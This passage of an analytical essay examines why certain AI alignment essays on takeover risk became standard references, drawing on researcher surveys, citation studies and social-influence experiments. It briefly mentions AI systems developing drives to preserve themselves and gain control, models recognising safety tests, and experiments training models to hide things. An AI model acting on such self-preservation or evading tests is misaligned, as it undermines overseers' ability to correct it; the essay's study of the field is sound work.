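Five of the 17 interviewees (Turner, Belrose, Cotra, Richard Ngo and Evan Hubinger) had contributed to the debate that the interviews were meant to survey, so it isn't surprising that they had firm opinions about takeover. Newcomers might have been more likely to repeat the last essay they had read.

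McLean approached several people at MIRI, but none was available to take part, which mattered because many of the participants criticised the institute. When asked what mistakes the safety movement had made, participants mentioned relying too much on theory, being insular, thinking too little for themselves, and putting others off with extreme views. Yudkowsky might have responded to each of these criticisms. McLean chose participants partly for their range of opinions and partly because they were easy to find, and advises readers not to give the results much weight.

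### A reading test for machine learning researchers

Everyone in these three samples already took AI risk seriously enough to work on it or talk about it. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, tried the arguments on outsiders. They chose authors at random from three leading machine learning conferences and asked them to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 people rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The combined order, from best to worst, was:

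1. The opening posts of Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI*
2. Vael Gates's talk on what AI researchers think about the risks
3. Sam Bowman's essay on why more language researchers should engage with safety
4. John Schulman's answers to frequent arguments about alignment
5. Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*
6. Paul Christiano's 2019 talk on current alignment work
7. Ajeya Cotra's *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021)
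8. Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI

The three lowest-ranked pieces were favourites in the effective altruism movement, and Gates and Burns also thought they were great. The researchers preferred technical pieces, especially by people in their own field. They disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fear, and they asked for evidence instead of speculation.

None of the three standard essays was on the list. It included a shorter, earlier text by Cotra and a survey of research directions by Christiano, but nothing by Yudkowsky. When a reader asked how *Without specific countermeasures* would have done, one of the organisers guessed not much better, because it makes a similar argument to Carlsmith's in a similar way. That guess is reasonable but untested. *AGI Ruin* might well have done worse, because it presupposes ideas that most of these readers wouldn't have known.

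Readers found Cotra's text roughly as informative as Schulman's and Russell's, but it came near the bottom because they liked it and agreed with it less. An essay that tells people something new and unwelcome could easily get scores like these.

Several commenters raised this problem and wanted the survey to ask how much each text had changed the reader's mind. Steinhardt's posts barely mention human extinction, so a reader can agree with all of them and carry on as before. One commenter pointed out that an article that didn't discuss AI risk could have won. For example, a researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent might move to 5 percent after reading Cotra but still tick "disagree", because Cotra is much more worried than that. Another might tick "strongly agree" for Steinhardt and stay at 1 percent. Cotra would then score lower than Steinhardt, even though only Cotra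 had changed a reader's mind.

The order of the list is also uncertain. When readers rated how much they liked each piece, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4. A commenter calculated that a gap this big would appear about 29 percent of the time if readers liked the two equally. The commenter treated the two sets of scores as coming from different people, but the same people read everything, so comparing each reader's own pair of scores might have been a more sensitive test. The gap between the top and bottom of the list is more likely to be real.

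Everyone also read the pieces in the same order. Carlsmith's and Cotra's came straight after Steinhardt's and may have seemed worse by comparison. The pieces carried their authors' names, and one reader suggested swapping them to test whether Cotra's essay would seem less speculative under the name of a famous machine learning researcher. The organisers didn't expect to have the time or money to do this.

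Another commenter objected that the survey seemed designed on the assumption that the arguments were right and only their presentation needed work. The commenter thought it would be more useful to find out why people who know the technology well have other priorities. Gates pointed to a separate set of about a hundred interviews on that question.

### How far the vocabulary has travelled

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a language model to extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 of those interviews, then turned the objections into nine statements for AI experts to rate. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 answered, about two thirds of them academics.

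Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. These are the shares who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it:

| Safety term | Unfamiliar | Machine learning term | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | Logistic regression | 2% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | Markov random fields | 41% |
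| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | Empirical risk minimization | 43% |

Yudkowsky tells readers who don't know about instrumental convergence that they need a different introduction, so by his own advice most of these experts shouldn't begin with *AGI Ruin*. Field's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of the idea, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The right-hand side of the table shows that more than 40 percent of AI experts don't know a standard term from the theory of their own subject, which makes it less shocking that they don't know a term from someone else's.

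People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Among the same experts, 51 percent agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, which is a large part of what instrumental convergence means. While 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent thought such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone in that group could think *AGI Ruin* is wildly exaggerated and still support work on the problem.

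The experts who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than people), 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it.

But people who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment, so the worry could come first. The link is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. They knew the terms and were very concerned, and their published averages are consistent with a group of only seven people. Even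 a group that small can strengthen a correlation in a sample of this size.

The survey included a better test of persuasion than Gates and Burns's. Each person rated the nine statements, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. One passage was by Stuart Russell, one was an old warning about technology by Bill Joy, and one was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

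Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Only 87 people were left by that stage, about 22 per passage, so a modest effect would have been easy to miss. They also spent less than five minutes reading. Someone who spends an evening on Cotra's essay and a week arguing about it with colleagues might react quite differently.

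Russell's passage was the best received of the four, while his essay had come fifth of eight in the earlier study, and both rankings depend partly on which other texts were included.

### Who answers, and what nobody has asked

These results suggest that the essays are well established in one community, that specialists accept parts of them, and that much of their vocabulary hasn't spread far outside that community. The samples are too small and selective to give reliable figures for any of this. If six of eight randomly chosen alignment researchers agreed with a statement, the true share among all alignment researchers could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 97 percent. The eight people in the DeepMind sample weren't chosen at random, so the uncertainty is even greater than that range shows.

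A larger sample doesn't correct for bias in who responds. About nine in ten of the experts Field wrote to didn't reply, and people who care about AI safety were probably more likely to. Among those who replied, 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If only 40 percent of the others would have agreed, the share among everyone Field contacted would be about 44 percent.

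More recent surveys have mostly asked alignment researchers what they think, not how they came to think it. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports about 125 researchers' answers to questions on demographics, personality traits and opinions about alignment. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked EA Forum readers in July 2026 about disputed claims that a panel of 14 researchers had already responded to, including whether safety tests will become useless once models can recognise them and whether current AI systems can suffer. Its authors promised a report comparing the panel's answers with the forum's.

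One commenter said he couldn't answer because his replies could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions. Another changed an answer after realising what the organisers had meant. An essay at least gives people a fixed text to agree or disagree with, as the DeepMind team did with Yudkowsky's list.

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks alignment researchers which of these essays they have read, in what order, and whether any essay changed their minds. Memory would be a problem for such a survey, since people are bad at saying where they got a belief they have held for years.

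A randomised test like Field's would avoid that, but it would have to be much larger. It would need roughly 250 readers for each essay to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points on a five-point scale. At Field's response rate, researchers would have to write to about 2,500 people per essay, and those who replied would also have to be willing to read all 43 points.

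## Explanations of why some essays become standard

No published survey shows how alignment researchers came to rely on these essays, so anyone who wants to explain it has to work backwards from links, comments and studies of how other things become popular. At least five explanations are plausible, and they lead you to expect different things:

| Explanation | What you would expect to see if it were the main cause |
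|---|---|
| Better arguments | Texts with similar arguments get similar numbers of links |
| A well-known author | Nearly everything the author writes gets many links |
| Being first to gather scattered claims | The essay has little new in it, but no earlier text has it all in one place |
| Ease of citation | Writers use the title or a number instead of explaining the idea |
| Self-reinforcing attention | Equally good texts end up with very different numbers of links |

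Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, an author's fame might attract the first few links to an essay, and those links might lead other people to find it and link to it too.

### Texts as shorthand for ideas

A chemist who needs a well-known rule about how reactions proceed can write "Hammond's postulate" and cite George Hammond's paper without explaining the rule. *Citation Data as Science Indicators*, by Garfield, Malin and Small, describes a study of highly cited chemistry papers like Hammond's. For each one, the researchers sampled later papers that cited it and noted the words around the reference. The more often chemists cited a paper, the more uniform those words tended to be.

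Henry Small called such papers "concept symbols" in 1978. He argued that a reference works a bit like a word, in that the people who use it gradually settle what it stands for, which may not be quite what its author meant. This is roughly what happened to Part I of Christiano's essay, which many people cited as a warning about simple tools.

Nobody seems to have repeated the chemistry study on the alignment essays. Someone could do so by collecting the sentences around links to *AGI Ruin*. If most writers linked to it for a single idea, such as "some people think we are almost certainly doomed", the essay would be a symbol for that idea. If they cited many different numbered items, they would be using it more like a reference book.

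Garfield and colleagues warn that an important paper need not be correct. Their example is polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out not to exist. Chemists who rejected the papers about it cited them many times, because polywater would have mattered enormously if it had been real. Critics of *AGI Ruin* have a similar reason to link to it.

They also expect citations to fall once an idea is so familiar that nobody needs to cite it, or once a newer paper puts it better. Niels Bohr's first 1913 paper on the structure of the atom had only six citations in 1973. So if people stopped linking to *AGI Ruin*, that wouldn't by itself show that they had stopped believing it.

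### How attention feeds on itself

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of famous scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. The name comes from a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. His main evidence was Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who had benefited from the effect and so had no obvious reason to complain about it.

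Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* gives an example from genetics. Richard Lewontin and John Hubby wrote two papers together and published them back to back in the same journal, with Hubby's name first on one and Lewontin's first on the other. Lewontin was much better known to readers, and the paper with his name first got about 525 citations, while the other got about 310. The two geneticists thought this was a clear case of the Matthew effect. It may be less clear than that, because Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's reported what they found with it, and some readers would have needed only the results.

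Merton's own paper is another example. He later admitted that he had used so much of Zuckerman's material that she should have been a co-author.

Cumulative advantage is the more general idea that success makes further success more likely. Derek Price turned it into a mathematical model of citations in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). In the simplest version, a post's chance of getting the next link is its share of all the links so far. This is plausible on a forum because writers often find a post by following a link from another post. Scientists also copy references from each other's papers.

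Suppose two equally good posts start with one link each. The next link is equally likely to go to either. If post A gets it, A has two links out of three, so its chance of getting the next one is 67 percent. If A gets that one too, its chance rises to 75 percent. The table shows how often one of the posts ends up with at least three times as many links as the other:

| New links | If links attract links | If each link is a coin toss |
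|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 11% |
| 100 | 50% | Less than 0.0001% |

When each link to a post makes further links to it more likely, chance differences between posts don't even out as they would with coin tosses. A gap of this size is about as likely after a hundred links as after ten. Readers could easily mistake the post with more links for the better one, though the example assumes the two are equally good.

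The model also favors early papers. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, calculated that the first papers in a field should collect citations much faster than later ones, "essentially regardless of content". Data from several fields often agreed closely with his predictions, though a small fraction of late papers received far more citations than predicted.

*Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) tests a similar prediction on research into scale-free networks, in which a few points have most of the connections. The founding paper, by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, had 9.78 times as many citations as expected from the pattern among 692 later papers, and the model predicted about 9.5. But the model only fits a field that begins cleanly with one paper, and alignment did not. *AGI Ruin* came out eight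 years after Bostrom's book and three years after Christiano's essay, so being early in the field doesn't explain its lead.

Age also matters less if some texts are better at attracting links than others. If only existing citations mattered, the oldest work would tend to have the most. *The Evolutions of the Rich get Richer and the Fit get Richer* (2017) separates these two processes in a management journal. Newman mentions an earlier study that found no evidence of a first-mover advantage among web pages, which are more like forum posts than journal papers are.

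### A music market with eight histories

It is hard to tell whether an essay succeeded through luck, because nobody can rerun 2022 to see whether *AGI Ruin* succeeds again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts found a way to run such a repeat with songs. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, who could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

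Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others could also see how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so each song had eight separate chances to become a hit.

In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than among the people who chose independently. A song's share of the downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, in which the researchers made other people's choices more noticeable by listing the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid.

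Quality still mattered. The songs people liked best when choosing independently never did very badly in the eight worlds, and the ones they liked least never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking in a new music market and showed it to some of the 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, which fits the earlier finding that good songs rarely do badly.

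### One early upvote

The second experiment is closer to what happens on LessWrong. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor worked with a news site where users vote on each other's comments. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to get an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither, so the upvoted comments weren't better than the others to begin with.

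When researchers upvoted a comment, the next person to see it was 32 percent more likely to upvote it than if they had left it alone, according to MIT News. The comment's final score was 25 percent higher on average. A downvote led to more downvotes, but also to upvotes from people who wanted to correct it, and the two roughly cancelled out.

The artificial upvote raised scores at least partly by changing people's opinions, since people with similar habits voted more favourably when they saw it. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team found little evidence that it also raised scores by attracting more of the people who like to upvote.

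Early upvotes raised scores in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. An essay on whether AI will kill everyone could belong in either group.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on 93,019 Reddit posts and a separate one on comments. One random upvote raised a post's final score by 11 percent on average. For comments, an upvote had no clear effect on the average score, but a downvote lowered it by 37 percent, so users didn't correct downvotes as they had on the news site. The two sites differ too much to expect the exact figures to hold on a third.

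### How far the experiments apply to a forum

Readers on LessWrong can see each post's karma, so early votes very probably matter there too. Established users' votes count for more, so one early vote from such a user can move a score more than the single vote did in either experiment.

But the effect of one vote is modest. If an early upvote had raised the karma of *AGI Ruin* by 11 percent, to the 870 it had in 2023, the essay would have had about 784 without that vote. That is still more than twice the karma of Cotra's essay. A well-known author may get dozens of favourable early votes, and neither vote experiment tested the effect of that many.

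Herding among voters also can't explain why *AGI Ruin* got so many more links than Christiano's reply, since the two posts had almost the same karma. Testing whether existing links to a post lead to more links would require an experiment that hid the links to some posts from some readers, and no forum seems to have run one.

Essays also differ from songs because they can be wrong. A reader who finds a mistake can point it out in the comments, and later readers may change their minds. Participants in the music market could take part only once and couldn't share opinions. Salganik and colleagues thought social influence was probably far stronger in the real world, which has critics and advertising, than in their experiment. Discussion could therefore correct a popular essay's mistakes or make people more likely to copy each other.

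Even the independent group in the music market shows only what people liked. If LessWrong hid all karma and links, its readers might choose essays more independently, but they could still prefer a persuasive essay that was wrong.

### Testing the explanations on *AGI Ruin*

In a comment under the essay, Evan Hubinger called Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody else had written the list a "ridiculously unfair criticism". He was confident that he or another alignment researcher (Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant) had already written about every core technical idea in it. He then went through the first 36 points, matched nearly all of them to thirteen earlier texts, and dismissed the others as answers to particular bad plans.

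Hubinger checked his own work by picking three points at random and quoting the earlier passage for each. Someone who disagreed with him had little objection to the passages for points 14 and 15 but said he was "quite off the mark" about point 32. In that point, Yudkowsky says that an AI good enough at imitating human writing to be powerful would have to contain a dangerous intelligence that works out what people would say. Hubinger's earlier text was about a different question, whether imitation would be good enough for useful work.

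One doubtful match out of three is weak evidence about the other 33 points. But even people who defended *AGI Ruin* mostly didn't claim its ideas were new. One said its main value was that "all of it is in one, short place". Without it, a writer citing the same material would have to link to thirteen texts and explain how they fit together.

This supports the explanation that the essay gathered scattered claims, but that can't fully explain why it became standard. In 2020, Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* had set out a general case for worrying about AI, and Hubinger himself cites it for four of Yudkowsky's points. But it didn't include a blunt statement that people were on course to fail. Another of Yudkowsky's defenders praised *AGI Ruin* for being much clearer and franker than earlier writing about why things looked hopeless. Someone who wants to identify the most pessimistic position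 can link to Yudkowsky, but hardly to Ngo.

Fame also helped. When Yudkowsky invited people to list difficulties he had left out, he joked that most of them didn't realise "how much of this entire field is myself wearing various trenchcoats". But Christiano is also famous in the field, and his reply got few links. Fame may lead people to read an essay without giving later writers a reason to cite it.

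It is harder to test whether the arguments were better. One commenter complained that the list assumes an AGI would try to kill everyone without specifically arguing for it. Yudkowsky had warned that he was skipping that background, so the omission isn't exactly a mistake, but it is a large gap for a standard reference. Like a top song in the music market, the essay may have been good enough to become a hit but needed something else to become the biggest one.

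### A similar argument that passed peer review

Ngo also wrote *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, which he first posted in August 2022, a few weeks after Cotra's essay. He developed it into a paper with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for 2024 after peer review.

The paper's argument is close to Cotra's, but it puts more emphasis on how a system might pick up goals that extend beyond its training tasks. It replaces Magma and Alex with references to experiments and states more carefully which steps are speculative.

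Ngo's paper has fewer forum links than Cotra's essay, but it should have about as many or more if the quality of the argument were the main cause. Cotra had a small head start, and her title may have helped. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* is a complete claim, so a writer can cite it without adding anything. Ngo's title only names a subject, so a reader has to open the paper to learn his view.

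The comparison is somewhat unfair to the paper, though, because pingbacks miss many references to it. People who cite it often link to the version hosted elsewhere or cite it in papers of their own. It may have done better than Cotra's essay among academics, who can cite it without having to explain why they rely on a blog post.

### The dispute over unreviewed essays

David Thorstad, the most optimistic of Carlsmith's reviewers, has criticised effective altruists for relying heavily on blog and forum posts that have not been peer-reviewed. Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors make a broader criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They examine the forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions around AI safety, and argue that the same overlapping communities recruit people, produce claims and help spread them.

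Hubinger's comment unintentionally supports them. He argued that Yudkowsky's ideas weren't original by naming four people, including himself, who had already written about all of those ideas. If a few colleagues develop an idea together and then cite each other, ten citations may amount to little more than one independent opinion.

In established sciences, too, the people who cite a specialty's founding works are mostly specialists who cite each other. Garfield and colleagues estimated that a specialty might have as few as five highly cited founding works. But a young chemist usually has to satisfy an independent editor and referees, and forum authors can avoid this, as Ahmed and her co-authors point out. AI alignment is still open to disagreement, since Open Philanthropy gave first prize in its contest to Pope's attack on a popular argument in the field.

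Defenders of the essays say that forums are faster than peer review. Ngo's paper reached the conference well over a year after it was first posted, and AI changed a lot in that time, but anyone could read the paper during review. The need for speed is a good reason to publish before review, but it doesn't justify skipping review, since authors can still seek it later.

They also point to open comments. Hubinger checked Yudkowsky's claim to originality against earlier work, as a good referee might have done, and somebody else then checked what Hubinger wrote. Anyone could read the whole exchange, whereas most referee reports stay private. The weakness is that Yudkowsky didn't have to change anything in response.

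The last defence of standard essays is that they give critics a shared target. One commenter made this case for *AGI Ruin*, while complaining that it doesn't go into much depth on the main counterarguments. The commenter argued that even readers who aren't convinced by the list can use it to say roughly where they disagree with Yudkowsky. This is a strong defence of citing an essay to identify a position, but it doesn't support citing the essay as evidence that the position is true. A bare link often doesn't show which the writer is doing.

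### Solved problems and stated problems

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists learn their trade largely by imitating solved problems, which he called exemplars. Galileo worked out how a ball that rolls down one slope climbs another. Christiaan Huygens then solved a harder problem about a swinging object by treating the object as a collection of simple pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli used the same approach for water flowing out of a tank. Each learned to see a new problem as similar to one already solved.

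Garfield and colleagues suggest that a specialty's most cited works can represent its paradigm. They note that the most cited papers of all describe methods, such as a procedure for measuring protein that biologists in many fields use.

None of the three standard essays on alignment is an exemplar in this sense. They all describe a problem that nobody has solved, so even a student who fully understands them won't know how to align an AI system.

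Writers imitate the essays. Christiano's first story led to others with more detail, and Cotra's Alex example gives people a pattern for thinking through what a training process might reward. But someone who copies Cotra gets another plausible story and, unlike a physics student who copies Huygens, can't find out whether it is right.

Experiments are better candidates for exemplars. The game in which a program learned to run right instead of fetching the coin is a good candidate because other researchers can build a similar game, change the training and see what the program learns. Researchers can also train a model to hide something and test whether a method exposes it. These experiments solve only small parts of the problem, but Galileo's experiments with slopes were limited in the same way and still served as exemplars.

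Kuhn also described what a field is like before its members agree on exemplars. Early writers on light each felt they had to rebuild the subject from the beginning, because they couldn't take any common set of beliefs for granted. Something similar happened when Bensinger wrote his own ten points and MIRI published another introduction three years after *AGI Ruin*.

A list of unsolved problems can guide a field. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert presented a list that eventually had 23 problems, and mathematicians still cite them by number. Mathematicians could usually agree on when a problem was solved, but alignment researchers don't yet agree on what would count as solving most of Yudkowsky's 43 points, or even on which of them are real problems.
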